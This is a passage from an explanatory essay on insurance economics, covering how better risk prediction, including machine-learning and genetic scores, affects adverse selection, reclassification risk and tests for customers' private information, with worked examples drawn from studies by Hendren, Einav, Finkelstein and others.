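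The single pool kept its safest members because its average cost was 150 above theirs, and they would pay 155 above their own cost for certainty. Removing the 200 group, whose cost was below average, widened that gap to 167, more than they would pay. When everyone will pay the same extra amount for certainty, a class keeps all its members only if that amount is at least the gap between its average cost and the cost of its safest members.

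A model that recognizes only the second-safest group is a little odd, but one that ranks customers correctly can also reduce cover if a few of them are very expensive, as in health insurance. Suppose eight people have an expected cost of 100, one of 300 and one of 1,200. If the insurer charges everyone the average cost of 230, and people will pay up to 155 more than their own expected cost, all ten buy. A model that separates the eight cheapest from the other two creates a second class with an average cost of 750. The person who costs 300 will pay at most 455 and drops out. With a perfect model, the insurer would charge that person 300 and they would buy again, so cover first falls and then recovers as prediction improves.

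Cover can also be measured by the share of expected losses that is insured, rather than the number of people. Dionne and Rothschild (2014) mention this criterion, proposed by Thomas (2008), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*. After the model picks out the 200 group, 75 per cent of people still have cover, but they account for 90 per cent of expected losses. The fall in cover looks smaller by this measure because the people who left had the lowest expected losses.

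### Information that destroys insurance

In these examples, customers know their own risk before the insurer does. If nobody knows it yet, a prediction can do a different kind of harm. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes this harm with an example about corn.

In one example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 next year, with probability 0.6, or 80, with probability 0.4. People can trade promises to deliver corn only if a particular one of these cases occurs. A unit promised for the good case costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a unit promised for the bad case costs 0.5. Somebody who secretly learns that the good case is coming can sell promises of 80 units in the bad case, which will turn out to be worthless, for 40 units today and use those to buy another 133 units for the good case. If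 everybody learns the same thing, bad-case promises become worthless at once and everyone ends up with the corn they would have had without trading. The information can therefore enrich one person who keeps it secret without benefiting the community, so people have reason to spend too much on getting it.

Early public information about a risk can make people worse off if their incomes depend on the outcome in different ways. A farmer who does well in wet years and one who does well in dry years can agree to protect each other, but only while neither knows the weather. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent until they had traded. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect. Early news can still help people who have time to change what they produce, such as a farmer who has not yet planted. The insurance equivalent is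 a prediction that leads to a repair or a medical treatment. *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, combines both effects in one model. In that model, public information helps people protect themselves but weakens the insurance market, and it can be undesirable on balance even when it is free and accurate.

*Measuring Ex Ante Welfare in Insurance Markets* (Hendren 2020) shows why the usual demand and cost curves miss this loss. In its example, each person has $30 and will lose between nothing and $10, with every amount equally likely. Before anyone knows their loss, each will pay about $5.50 for full cover that costs $5 to provide. If everyone instead learns their exact loss before buying, someone who will lose $2 will pay at most $2, so at any price the insurer attracts only people whose losses are at least as large as the price. No price breaks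 even, and the market disappears. But each person will now pay exactly what they cost to insure, so the demand and marginal cost curves are the same line, and the standard measure of harm, the area between them, is zero.

Hendren's correction asks what people would have paid, before learning anything, for a larger insured share of the population. If the government balances its budget, a larger share means a lower price for buyers and a charge on everybody else. That moves money to the buyers, who have less to spend. For an insured share *s*, the extra value of covering one more person is

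*s*(1 − *s*) × (−*D*′(*s*)) × *M*,

where −*D*′(*s*) is how steeply demand falls and *M* is the percentage by which an extra dollar is worth more to buyers than to non-buyers. With half the people insured, buyers pay $5 and non-buyers lose $2.50 on average, so buyers are $2.50 poorer. At the risk aversion in the example, that makes a dollar worth about 30 per cent more to them. The demand line falls by $10 from one end to the other, so the extra value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.3, or $0.75. Added up over the whole market, and together with ordinary demand, these amounts give back the original $5.50.

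Hendren applied the method to subsidized health insurance for people in Massachusetts with incomes of about one and a half times the poverty line. On the standard measure, the best price was $1,581, at which 41 per cent would buy. From the standpoint of people who did not yet know their health, the best price was $1,117, at which 54 per cent would buy. Covering everybody would lose $45 a person on the standard measure, but people who did not yet know their health would pay $169 to have everybody covered. The $169 figure depends on how risk-averse people are, but it stays positive over a wide range of plausible levels of risk aversion. The method also assumes that buyers and non-buyers have similar incomes and the same attitude to risk, which is easier to accept for a narrow band of low earners than for a whole country.

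### When the customers already know

Most customers know something about their own risk, so a better model gives the insurer some information that customers already have. Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow worked out in 1986 when this raises efficiency. Dionne and Rothschild restate the result for a market with high-risk and low-risk customers, in which insurers can vary the amount of cover as well as the price.

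Suppose each customer has 100, might lose 75, and has well-being equal to the square root of the money they end up with. High-risk customers have a 40 per cent chance of the loss, so full cover for them costs 30. Low-risk customers have a 20 per cent chance, so full cover for them costs 15. An insurer that offered full cover at 15 would attract both groups and lose money. It can instead sell a cheap policy so small that high-risk customers prefer to pay 30 for full cover. This policy pays out about 16 of the 75, and low-risk customers carry the rest of the loss themselves.

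When few customers are high-risk, the low-risk ones can do better by subsidizing them. The subsidy makes the full policy more attractive to high-risk customers, so the insurer can enlarge the small policy without drawing them into it. With these numbers, low-risk customers gain from paying the subsidy if fewer than about 26 per cent of customers are high-risk.

A model sorts people into two classes of equal size, one with a larger share of high-risk customers than the other. The effect on the pool depends on the share in each class.

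- If the shares are 30 and 50 per cent, nothing changes. Neither class is safe enough for the subsidy, and nor was the market as a whole, so everybody gets the same policies as before.
- If they are 10 and 70 per cent, the market as a whole was too risky for the subsidy but the safer class is not. Everyone in the safer class gets a better deal, and everyone in the riskier class gets the same one as before.
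- If they are 10 and 30 per cent, only 20 per cent of the whole market is high-risk, so the subsidy already existed. The safer class gains. In the riskier class the subsidy ends, and both kinds of customer lose.

Crocker and Snow showed that banning classification is inefficient even when classification makes one class worse off. The government could allow it and use taxes on particular policies to compensate the losers, and the winners would still be better off. Casey Rothschild's *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011) extended this result to classification that costs money. A government could also protect the losers with compulsory basic insurance at a common price, and let insurers classify customers only for additional cover.

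This is a strong argument against a ban by itself, provided that somebody compensates the losers. Dionne and Rothschild warn that a government may not know how large the existing subsidies are, especially when the technology is changing quickly. They had genetic tests in mind, but machine-learning models change quickly too. The result also assumes that customers already knew their risk. Reviewing the literature in *The Theory of Risk Classification*, Crocker, Rothschild and Snow (2025) conclude that the efficiency of classification depends partly on whether applicants learn about their own risk from it. A homeowner whose quote doubles after a model analyses photographs of the roof has probably learned something new about their risk, and can no longer buy insurance against that discovery.

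### Adverse selection against reclassification risk

Customers who know their risk this year seldom know what it will be in twenty years. They therefore face reclassification risk, the risk that their predicted cost, and so their premium, will rise later. Charging everyone the same price removes this risk but encourages adverse selection, so it matters which does more harm.

Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, estimated both for the employees of a large American firm. They had three years of health plan choices and medical claims, and Johns Hopkins software that predicted each person's spending from past diagnoses and costs. With these they simulated a market in which everybody had to buy either a generous policy covering about 90 per cent of average costs or a basic one covering about 60 per cent.

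With a single price for everyone, the generous policy disappeared and everybody bought the basic one for $4,051 a year. A typical employee would have paid $619 a year to have the generous policy at its average cost instead. Handel and colleagues then let insurers divide people into four equally large classes by predicted spending. The basic policy now cost $289 in the healthiest class, and $1,467, $4,577 and $9,802 in the others. The generous policy returned only in the healthiest class, where 35 per cent bought it. They also estimated the overall effect on a 25-year-old who does not know how their health will change before 65. This person would pay $3,082 a year to go back to the single price, about five times the $619 loss from adverse selection.

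The next table shows the same market as insurers divide it more finely. The last column is the amount the 25-year-old would pay each year to return to a single price, assuming a constant income.

| Number of price classes | Share with the generous policy | Yearly loss against a single price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | $1,920 |
| 4 | 10% | $3,082 |
| 6 | 18% | $3,951 |
| 8 | 15% | $4,649 |
| 10 | 17% | $5,357 |
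| 20 | 19% | $8,590 |
| 50 | 37% | $11,578 |
| One for each level of risk | 73% | $14,733 |

Finer pricing improves cover overall, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Cover falls slightly between six and eight classes, which shows that better sorting can also reduce it. The loss from reclassification grows with each increase in the number of classes. The share in the bottom row, 73 per cent, is as high as it should be, because the other 27 per cent prefer the basic policy for their own reasons.

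The largest losses are more than twice the average medical spending of $6,099, but they should be treated with caution because they depend on a formula for risk aversion that gives great weight to the few people facing enormous premiums. The estimate for four price classes also ranges from $2,220 to $3,626, depending on how risk-averse people are assumed to be. Managers' pay rose steeply with age, so if they could not borrow, they valued cheap insurance in their twenties enough to prefer four price classes to one by $886 a year. That advantage disappears if insurers may also price by age, since young people then get a low price anyway. Handel and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people could save and borrow, and their main conclusion still held.

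They also explain why an earlier study by Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney found much smaller losses. The employees in that study could always switch to a cheap plan, and no premium could exceed twice the cost of covering a person of average health. The study also covered only two years of a young and healthy workforce. The harm from better prediction therefore depends a good deal on how far premiums can rise. A market with fine price classes and a firm ceiling on premiums might keep some of the extra cover and avoid the worst of the risk, but somebody would have to pay for the customers above the ceiling.

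### Why long-term contracts are rare

In principle, people could insure against reclassification risk. Handel and colleagues cite a 1995 proposal by the economist John Cochrane, in which each one-year policy would pay that year's medical bills and, if the customer's health got worse, a sum large enough to cover their higher future premiums. Customers whose health improved would owe the insurer money. The proposal therefore works only if customers pay what they owe, perhaps because they have put up money in advance.

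Binding only the insurer is easier. Suppose everybody costs 200 this year, and next year half will cost 100 and half will cost 300. If the insurer promises a price of 200 in both years, the healthy half will leave next year for a rival charging 100, and the insurer will lose 100 on everyone who stays. It can instead charge 300 this year and promise everybody a price of 100 next year. No rival can beat that price, so the healthy have no reason to leave. The insurer collects 400 from each customer over the two years and pays out 400 on average. If customers can afford only 250 this year, the insurer can still promise them a price next year of 100 if they are healthy and no more than 200 if they are not.

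*Optimal Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts* (Ghili, Handel and colleagues, 2024) works out the best contracts of this type and argues that they could greatly reduce reclassification risk without the adverse selection that comes with price regulation. An earlier version, *The Welfare Effects of Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts*, found that they came close to the best possible outcome for people whose incomes stay flat. People with rising incomes gained less and preferred a single price for everyone, as under the 2010 Affordable Care Act.

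These contracts are rare partly because the extra payment at the start falls due when people are young and earn least. Better prediction makes this payment larger, because the insurer has to prepare for healthy customers leaving once rivals can identify them. Health insurers would also have to commit decades ahead to paying for treatments that do not exist yet. Life insurers avoid this problem because their policies pay a fixed sum, and twenty-year policies at a fixed premium are common. In the United States, most working-age people get health cover through an employer and lose it when they leave. In most countries with private health insurers, price regulation already limits reclassification risk, which reduces demand for long-term contracts. Germany is an exception, and *Long-Term Health Insurance* studies its private market using 400,000 long-term contracts from one of the country's biggest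 insurers.

### Does individual pricing end pooling?

Some writers think that better prediction will end insurance as a shared fund. Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, summarizes the argument of the political scientists Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm in *Big Data and the Welfare State*. They argue that people once supported large common pools partly because they could not tell whether they would gain or lose from them. Now that insurers can tell good risks from bad, low-risk people have a reason to press for separate pools, or for public insurance that charges by risk. Iversen and Rehm report that branches of insurance that are allowed to use the new data, such as life insurance, have already divided their customers into finer groups. They think the law, rather than a lack of information, is now the main obstacle to doing this in health insurance.

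Herzog finds this plausible but incomplete. A reviewer of the book pointed out that the American reform of 2010 extended common pools when data were already plentiful. Herzog adds that better data may show people how much of their low risk is luck, which could make them more willing to share risk. A reader called dsquared, commenting on the essay, recalled arguing twenty years earlier that a person's risk of illness corresponds poorly to the insurer's financial risk, so people overestimated how much insurers would use big data to vary prices.

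In July 2026, *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling* (Green, 2026) reported that leaders at the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said the data now exist to replace broad groups, such as wooden houses near a fire hydrant, with something close to a price for each customer. The association's members make up about two thirds of the American property and casualty insurance market. State regulators first want assurances that insurers will not misuse the data.

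Judson Boomhower, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told Green that the large insurers differ widely in how finely they price wildfire risk. Building a detailed pricing system is expensive, and getting regulators to approve it can be too, so some insurers have held off. Boomhower thought that individual prices would give owners a stronger reason to replace a roof or clear vegetation, but that they would also have a real drawback.

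The usual reply is that insurers will always have chance losses to pool, however well they predict. Suppose that half of all drivers have a 5 per cent chance of a claim this year and half have a 15 per cent chance. A model that sorted them perfectly would account for less than 3 per cent of the variance in who makes a claim. The rest is chance, and drivers with the same risk can still pool it. Even in health, where past illness is a good guide, much of the variation remains unpredicted. In data from Handel and colleagues, predictions based on past diagnoses and spending accounted for about 24 per cent of the variance in a year's medical costs, and 18 per cent for people aged 60 to 65.

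This reply is correct about chance losses, but people who fear the end of pooling mostly worry that riskier customers will have to pay more. Herzog borrows a distinction from the philosopher Martin O'Neill between mutual insurance, in which people pay according to the risk they bring, and solidaristic insurance, in which everyone pays the same. Better prediction leaves mutual insurance mostly intact but makes solidaristic insurance hard to sustain without compulsion. If a claim costs 2,000 on average, the safer drivers in the example should pay 100 a year and the riskier ones 300, even though the model can hardly predict who will crash. Luck tends to even out over a driver's life, but the price difference adds up, and after twenty years each riskier driver has paid 4,000 more.

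## Testing how much private information remains

The effect of a better model depends heavily on what customers already know about their own risk. Insurers cannot observe this directly, so economists infer it from who buys cover and who later claims.

### Do people with more cover claim more?

Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, proposed what economists now call the positive correlation test. The test compares people whom the insurer would charge the same price for the same cover, to see whether those who buy more cover also claim more. If customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, the riskier ones should buy more cover, so cover and claims should rise together.

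In its simplest form, the researcher fits two equations:

cover = *Xβ* + *ε*

claims = *Xγ* + *μ*

Here *X* is the set of facts the insurer uses to set prices, *ε* is the part of a customer's choice of cover that *X* does not explain, and *μ* is the corresponding part of their claims. A positive correlation between *ε* and *μ* is evidence of private information, provided both equations include every fact used in pricing. Smokers may buy more life insurance and die earlier, but this is not evidence of private information if the insurer already charges them more for smoking.

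Chiappori and Salanié applied the test to young French drivers in a 1989 industry survey. Every driver had to insure against harm to others and could choose to insure their own car too. To their surprise, the correlation was close to zero. *Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, found a positive correlation in French data. Most studies of health insurance also find a positive correlation, but a study of American long-term care insurance found a negative one.

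A positive correlation can come from adverse selection or from moral hazard, and the test cannot separate the two.

The correlation between cover and claims can also be zero when buyers have private information. Suppose 300 drivers all receive the same quote. A hundred know that they drive badly, have a 20 per cent chance of a claim, and buy full cover. Another hundred are anxious and careful, have a 5 per cent chance, and also buy full cover. The last hundred have a 12.5 per cent chance and buy the minimum. The average chance of a claim is 12.5 per cent both for drivers with full cover and for those with the minimum, so the test finds no correlation, although the bad drivers are acting on private information.

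Several studies find a positive correlation between coverage and risk for annuities, which pay an income for life, but not for life insurance, which pays out at death. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using "Unused Observables" in Insurance Markets*, Finkelstein and Poterba (2014) suggest that cautious and wealthy people buy more of both products and also live longer, which would strengthen the correlation for annuities and hide it for life insurance. They also cite a different explanation from He (2009), that people who privately expect to die soon buy life insurance and then die, so a survey of the living misses many of them. That study looked only at potential new buyers and found a positive correlation.

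### Following costs as the price changes

The cost-curve test checks whether average cost falls when a price cut unrelated to the buyers' characteristics brings in more customers. If it does, there is adverse selection and not just moral hazard, because all the buyers hold the same contract. The test also counts it as selection when people buy cover because they expect to use more medical care once they have it.

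Einav and colleagues applied this test to the Alcoa employees. In 2004 the company let the heads of about 40 business units choose among seven price lists for the same health plans. The sample was 3,779 salaried employees with family cover who had chosen one of two plans. The main difference was that families on the basic plan paid the first $500 of their ordinary medical bills in full.

In the table, the extra price is how much more an employee paid per year for the generous plan than for the basic one. The extra cost is how much more the generous plan would pay towards the family's medical bills.

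| Extra price | Employees | Share choosing the generous plan | Average extra cost, generous plan | Average extra cost, basic plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $384 | 2,939 | 67% | $451 | $425 |
| $466 | 67 | 66% | $499 | $423 |
| $489 | 7 | 43% | $661 | $517 |
| $495 | 526 | 64% | $459 | $421 |
| $570 | 199 | 46% | $493 | $439 |
| $659 | 41 | 49% | $489 | $449 |

At every price, the families who chose the generous plan had higher extra costs than those who chose the basic one. This positive correlation could come from selection or from moral hazard. The cost-curve test uses only the fourth column, where costs tend to rise with the price. Einav and colleagues fitted straight lines to the data and found that average cost rises by about 16 cents for each dollar increase in price, with a standard error of about 6 cents. A $100 price increase reduces the share choosing the generous plan by 7 percentage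 points.

These slopes produce the estimated loss of $9.55 per employee per year (95 per cent confidence interval $1 to $40). In a competitive market, the generous plan would cost about $464 extra and 62 per cent of employees would choose it, compared with 76 per cent at the efficient price of $264. No employee faced a price below $384, so the estimate depends on extending the lines beyond the data.

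The loss is small partly because the two plans were similar. For two thirds of the families, the generous plan's extra cost was exactly $450, because it paid 90 per cent of the first $500 and both plans paid 90 per cent of ordinary bills above the deductible. Private information could have had a larger effect if families had been choosing between the generous plan and no insurance.

Suitable price differences and claims are both rare. Einav and Finkelstein point out that researchers can use predicted costs instead of actual claims. The experimenters in rural Pakistan did this by predicting each person's costs from a survey. Using predicted costs makes smaller experiments possible, but it can detect selection only on the facts in the survey. If someone bought insurance because of a pain the survey did not cover, the prediction would not reflect it.

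### Facts that insurers collect but do not price

Customers can also gain an advantage from facts in the insurer's own files. Finkelstein and Poterba's test looks for an "unused observable", a fact about the customer that predicts both purchases and claims but does not affect the price. The researcher adds this fact, *W*, to the two equations:

cover = *Xβ* + *Wa* + *ε*

claims = *Xγ* + *Wd* + *μ*

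If *a* and *d* are both nonzero, the market works as if customers had private information, even if the insurer knows *W*. This holds whether *W* reflects risk or attitudes to risk, so differences in caution don't invalidate the test.

Finkelstein and Poterba studied 52,824 people who bought annuities from a large British insurer between 1988 and 1998. Retirees with tax-favoured pension savings had to buy an annuity at the time, but they could choose among several kinds. The insurer's high-risk customers are those who live a long time. It used only customers' age and sex to set prices, although it also had their postcodes. Finkelstein and Poterba used each postcode to find the customer's ward, an area of about 9,000 people, and looked up the residents' education, occupations and health in the 1991 census.

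The ward where an annuitant lived predicted survival. A man who bought an annuity at 65 in 1994 and was still alive in 1998 had a 10.7 per cent chance of dying in the next five years if his ward had an average level of education, and a 9.7 per cent chance if it was one standard deviation better educated. Pricing on the occupations in the ward would have changed annuity payments by at least 5 per cent for about 17 per cent of 65-year-old men and 8 per cent of 65-year-old women.

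People in better-educated wards also bought larger annuities. One standard deviation more education raised the first year's payment by about 14 to 25 per cent. Finkelstein and Poterba report the increase as 0.13 to 0.22 per cent and call it modest, but those figures are changes in the logarithm of the payment.

The test cannot by itself rule out moral hazard, since people with a large annuity might take better care of themselves. But richer British men also lived longer at ages when few of them could have had an annuity, which makes selection the better explanation. A customer's own income or education would probably predict more than the ward average, because differences between wards account for only 11 to 26 per cent of the variation between individuals on each measure. Even after Finkelstein and Poterba controlled for the ward, people who chose a guarantee that payments would continue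 for some years after an early death still tended to die sooner. Their earlier paper on a different British insurer, *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, also found patterns of this kind, but no difference in mortality between buyers of large and small annuities. A test that measured cover only by the size of the payment would have missed the selection there.

Finkelstein and Poterba consider several reasons why an insurer might not use a customer's postcode to set prices, even though the postcode is useful and the insurer already has it. Customers might lie about where they live, and rivals might copy a new price formula without paying for the research. They think the most likely reason is that insurers fear regulators and public anger. In the following decade, British insurers began to price annuities by postcode.

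The test can detect private information but cannot rule it out, because the researcher may lack the right fact. Machine learning could greatly widen the search by screening hundreds of candidate facts. Some would predict purchases and claims by chance, so the researcher would need to check each finding on customers whose data the model had not used.

### Repeating the French test with a neural network

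Machine learning can also improve the positive correlation test, which requires the researcher to control for everything the insurer uses to set prices. The French insurers named eight important facts about the driver and the car. With nine age groups, eight professions, ten regions and so on, these facts can be combined in more than two million ways. Chiappori and Salanié used about fifty control variables, which may have been too few. One version of their test also assumed the same correlation for every driver.

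Maliar and Salanié (2024), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, returned to the same survey and used the 6,333 drivers who had held a licence for a year or less. In the raw data, 7.6 per cent of drivers with only the compulsory cover had an accident that was their fault, against 5.7 per cent of those with comprehensive cover. They trained a neural network to estimate, from the eight facts, the probability of each combination of cover and claim. For a driver with characteristics *x*, the correlation is then

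*ρ*(*x*) = (*p*₁₁ − *pq*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the probability of buying comprehensive cover, *q* is the probability of a claim and *p*₁₁ is the probability of both. If cover and claims are unrelated, *p*₁₁ equals *pq* and the correlation is zero.

The networks predicted much better than the older model. Compared with a model that ignores the driver's characteristics, the older model reduced prediction error by 43 per cent for the choice of cover and 14 per cent for claims, while the networks reduced it by 62 and 36 per cent. These figures probably overstate the networks' advantage a little, because Maliar and Salanié chose the networks' designs using the same test data they used to measure the error.

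Errors in the estimated probabilities can distort the correlation. They have fairly little effect on the numerator, which is the average product of the prediction errors for cover and claims, because a small mistake in *p* is multiplied by the error for claims, which averages out to zero. Mistakes do not cancel this way in the denominator. Maliar and Salanié therefore regress the estimated correlations in each group of drivers on two terms that measure how sensitive the correlations are to mistakes in *p* and *q*, and keep the part that does not depend on those terms.

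Before this correction, the estimated correlations for individual drivers ranged from −0.10 to 0.09. After it, the average correlations for drivers grouped by car age ranged from −0.005 to 0.003. Two other machine-learning methods, random forests and boosted trees, also gave averages close to zero. The result from 2000 hardly changed, even with far better controls.

Those averages look more precise than the data allow. In a separate check, Maliar and Salanié trained the network on some of the drivers, sorted the rest by predicted correlation and measured the actual correlation in the lowest quarter. It was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.01. This wider interval is more believable, since a quarter of the sample is only about 1,600 people, and chance can easily move a correlation by 0.025 in a group that size. Because claims are rare, even a correlation of 0.03 would mean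 that the claim rates of drivers with more and less coverage differed by about 1.6 percentage points, against an average of 6.9 per cent. The data make strong selection in the whole sample unlikely, but moderate selection in one group of drivers could go unnoticed. People who have been driving for less than a year may also not yet know how well they drive.

Flexible controls can also hide selection against the insurer's actual price. Suppose the insurer's formula understates the risk of young drivers with powerful cars, as traditional formulas can. Those drivers are charged too little and have good reason to buy more cover. The network learns this combination and controls for it, so the test finds no correlation despite the selection. A null result from the network therefore suggests that drivers know little beyond what the insurer's data contain. To test whether they know more than the price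 reflects, the researcher has to control for the insurer's actual formula, including its mistakes.

### Who predicts better?

Whaley and Franco (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Examine Adverse Selection vs. Cream Skimming*, compared how well patients' and insurers' information predicts medical spending. They applied several machine-learning models to the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a nationally representative American survey. Past medical claims predicted spending much better than demographics, socioeconomic status, or health status. They concluded that insurers with claims data can predict spending more accurately than patients can, and that insurers selecting healthy customers may be a bigger concern than adverse selection.

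This finding comes from a conference abstract with no sample size or accuracy figures, so the size of the gap is unclear. Whaley and Franco also compared datasets rather than patients with insurers. Patients also know a lot about their past treatment, and someone who has just booked a knee operation knows to expect a large bill that does not appear in last year's claims. An insurer usually lacks a first-time applicant's full claims history.

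*Big data and LASSO improve health insurance risk prediction* (2026), a summary by the publisher KeAi, describes a study by Ruo Jia, Shaoran Li and Yuzhe Yin of Chinese critical-illness insurance, which pays out when a customer develops a serious disease. The study used an insurer's applications and claims, public medical-claim records, and smartphone data that applicants had agreed to share, including signals about devices, locations, apps and credit enquiries.

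LASSO fits a prediction formula with a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, so facts that help little get a weight of zero. A grouped version keeps or drops whole categories of facts, so an insurer can see which ones it need not pay to collect. Adding the new data and using LASSO improved predictions for people whose data had not been used to fit the model. Phone data helped even when the model already included medical histories, and the most useful categories were personal devices, recent travel and credit records.

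KeAi's summary does not give the sample size or the size of the improvement, so readers cannot tell from it whether the gain would justify the cost. Jia and colleagues present their results as predictions, not causal findings. They measured health risk partly through earlier medical claims, and predicting those is not quite the same as predicting future illness. They also did not measure what the applicants knew or whether it affected how much cover they bought.

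### Why better accuracy does not mean less selection

An insurer that predicts losses more accurately can still face as much adverse selection as before, because selection depends on what customers know that isn't reflected in the price. Suppose homeowners have an expected loss of 100, to which a bad roof adds 200 and a careless habit with candles adds 100. This gives four groups, assumed to be equally large, with expected losses of 100, 200, 300 and 400. Owners know their own habits but not the state of their roofs, and they will pay up to 40 more than the loss they expect.

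If an insurer charges all owners the same price, the average cost is 250. Careful owners expect to lose 200 on average and will pay 240, so they leave, and the price rises to 300. The insurer then buys a model that recognizes bad roofs from photographs, and owners learn from their quotes which kind of roof they have. The average cost is 150 for good roofs and 350 for bad ones, but careful owners will pay only 140 if their roof is good and 340 if it is bad, so they leave again. Half the owners are still uninsured, even though the model accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in expected losses.

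A model that recognized only the careless owners would account for just 20 per cent of that variation, but it would let the insurer charge careful owners 200 and careless ones 300, and everybody would buy. The less accurate model can therefore remove all of the adverse selection when the more accurate one removes none.

Using data from Alcoa, Einav and colleagues estimated separate demand and cost curves for families with three, four, and five or more insured members, as if competing insurers priced by family size. They found adverse selection in each group, and the average loss from it rose from $9.55 to $12.92 per employee. The first figure is uncertain enough that the increase may be due to chance, but the estimates provide no evidence that pricing on more information reduced the loss.

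To find out whether a new model has reduced selection, an insurer would have to repeat one of the tests among customers who get the same price under that model. For example, the Chinese insurer could randomly vary the price it offers to applicants with the same predicted risk and check whether those who buy at the higher price claim more.

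## When customers hold a prediction that insurers may not use

Most tests for private information use data on people who already have a policy, so they miss everyone the insurer turned away. In the United States, the four largest health insurers rejected one in seven applications for individual cover between 2007 and 2009, and between 12 and 23 per cent of 65-year-olds have a condition that would stop them buying long-term care insurance. These people are riskier than average, but fewer than a quarter of those whom long-term care insurers would reject enter a nursing home within five years. Insurers were mostly free to charge them more, and Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, asked why they refused to cover them at any price.

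Hendren argues that people who are already ill know much more about their risk than an insurer can check. An insurer can see that an applicant has had a stroke, but it cannot easily verify whether the applicant's children would provide care at home, whether the applicant will keep up physiotherapy, or how strongly they want to go on living alone. If it quoted a price for stroke patients, those who expected to need a nursing home would accept, and raising the price would only leave a riskier group of buyers.

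### The implicit tax

Hendren measures this problem with the implicit tax, which is how much riskier the average buyer is than the marginal buyer, expressed as a percentage mark-up. Take a policy that pays $1 if the customer suffers a loss and collects a premium only if they do not. For a customer whose chance of a loss is *r*, the insurer breaks even at a premium of *r*/(1 − *r*). But riskier people will want the policy at that price too. If *m* is the average chance of a loss among everyone whose risk is *r* or higher, the insurer has to charge *m*/(1 − *m*). The implicit tax on the customer is therefore

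*t*(*r*) = [*m*/(1 − *m*)] ÷ [*r*/(1 − *r*)] − 1.

The table works this out for five equally large groups whom an insurer cannot tell apart.

| Chance of a loss | Average chance, this group and riskier ones | Fair premium | Premium the insurer needs | Implicit tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.11 | 0.43 | 286% |
| 20% | 35% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 115% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 40% | 45% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 23% |
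| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

If people will pay 30 per cent more than their fair premium, only the two riskiest of the five groups can buy insurance. If they will pay only 20 per cent more, only the riskiest group can. Hendren usually reports the lowest tax among the safest 80 per cent of people, which is 23 per cent here. This excludes the riskiest people because an insurer is unlikely to set up a policy for so few customers, and estimates for such a small group are unreliable.

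The tax rises quickly when the risks are more spread out. If the five groups' chances of a loss were 5, 10, 20, 35 and 80 per cent, the average would still be 30 per cent, but the lowest tax among the safest four groups would be 151 per cent. If chances of a loss were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the tax would never fall below 100 per cent.

Hendren proves that when the tax is more than people will pay at every level of risk, insurers cannot profitably sell any policy, whatever prices and amounts of cover they offer. The proof uses the fact that the first dollar of cover is worth the most to a customer. If nobody will pay the insurer's break-even price for that dollar, nobody will pay the break-even price for a larger policy.

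To estimate the tax, Hendren used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans to give their chance, from 0 to 100, of events such as entering a nursing home. People answer such questions badly, and many just say 0, 50 or 100. Hendren therefore checked how well the answers predicted later events among people who looked alike to an insurer, rather than taking the answers at face value. He used insurers' underwriting guidelines to separate people whom insurers would reject from those they would accept.

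| Market | Implicit tax, people insurers reject | Implicit tax, people insurers accept | Mark-up people might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 83% | 16% | at most about 60% for most 65-year-olds |
| Disability | 66% | 7% | 46 to 109% |
| Life | 43% | 35% | about 37% |

None of the taxes for accepted people is statistically distinguishable from zero. The case is strongest for long-term care, where the tax on rejected people is clearly more than most would pay. In disability insurance, the tax is within the range people might pay, although Hendren thinks that range is too high. In life insurance, the gap between rejected and accepted people could be due to chance. The 37 per cent comes from a simple calculation that assumes a loss reduces a person's spending by a tenth.

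Hendren concludes that healthy people are much alike, while sick people differ in ways that are hard to observe. This would explain why annuity sellers do not reject anyone. Some people know they will probably die young, but hardly anyone knows they will live exceptionally long. It would also explain why several studies found little adverse selection in life and long-term care insurance, since insurers had already rejected the applicants who knew the most about their own risk.

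### A score made from a million genetic variants

Unlike a stroke patient's family arrangements, a genetic test result is easy for an insurer to verify, but many countries do not let insurers use it. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024, revised May 2026) estimates what would happen if customers knew their genetic risk of common diseases and insurers could not use it to set prices.

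The prediction is a polygenic index, a score that adds up the effects of a million or more genetic variants on a person's risk of one disease. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of very many people with and without the disease. Each effect is tiny, so the estimates are noisy. Azevedo and colleagues used software that shrinks the weights of variants weakly linked to the disease, much as LASSO does with weak predictors. Larger samples improve the index. After a study of 5.4 million people, the index for height accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Indexes for many diseases account for 5 to 10 per cent of the variation, up from nothing in the early 2000s. Mail-order DNA testing companies already sell disease assessments based on such indexes, often for less than $150.

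Azevedo and colleagues chose critical illness insurance because its claims follow directly from a diagnosis. The policy pays a lump sum, usually for cancer, heart disease or stroke. Premiums are typically fixed at the start, and buyers can typically renew until about 65.

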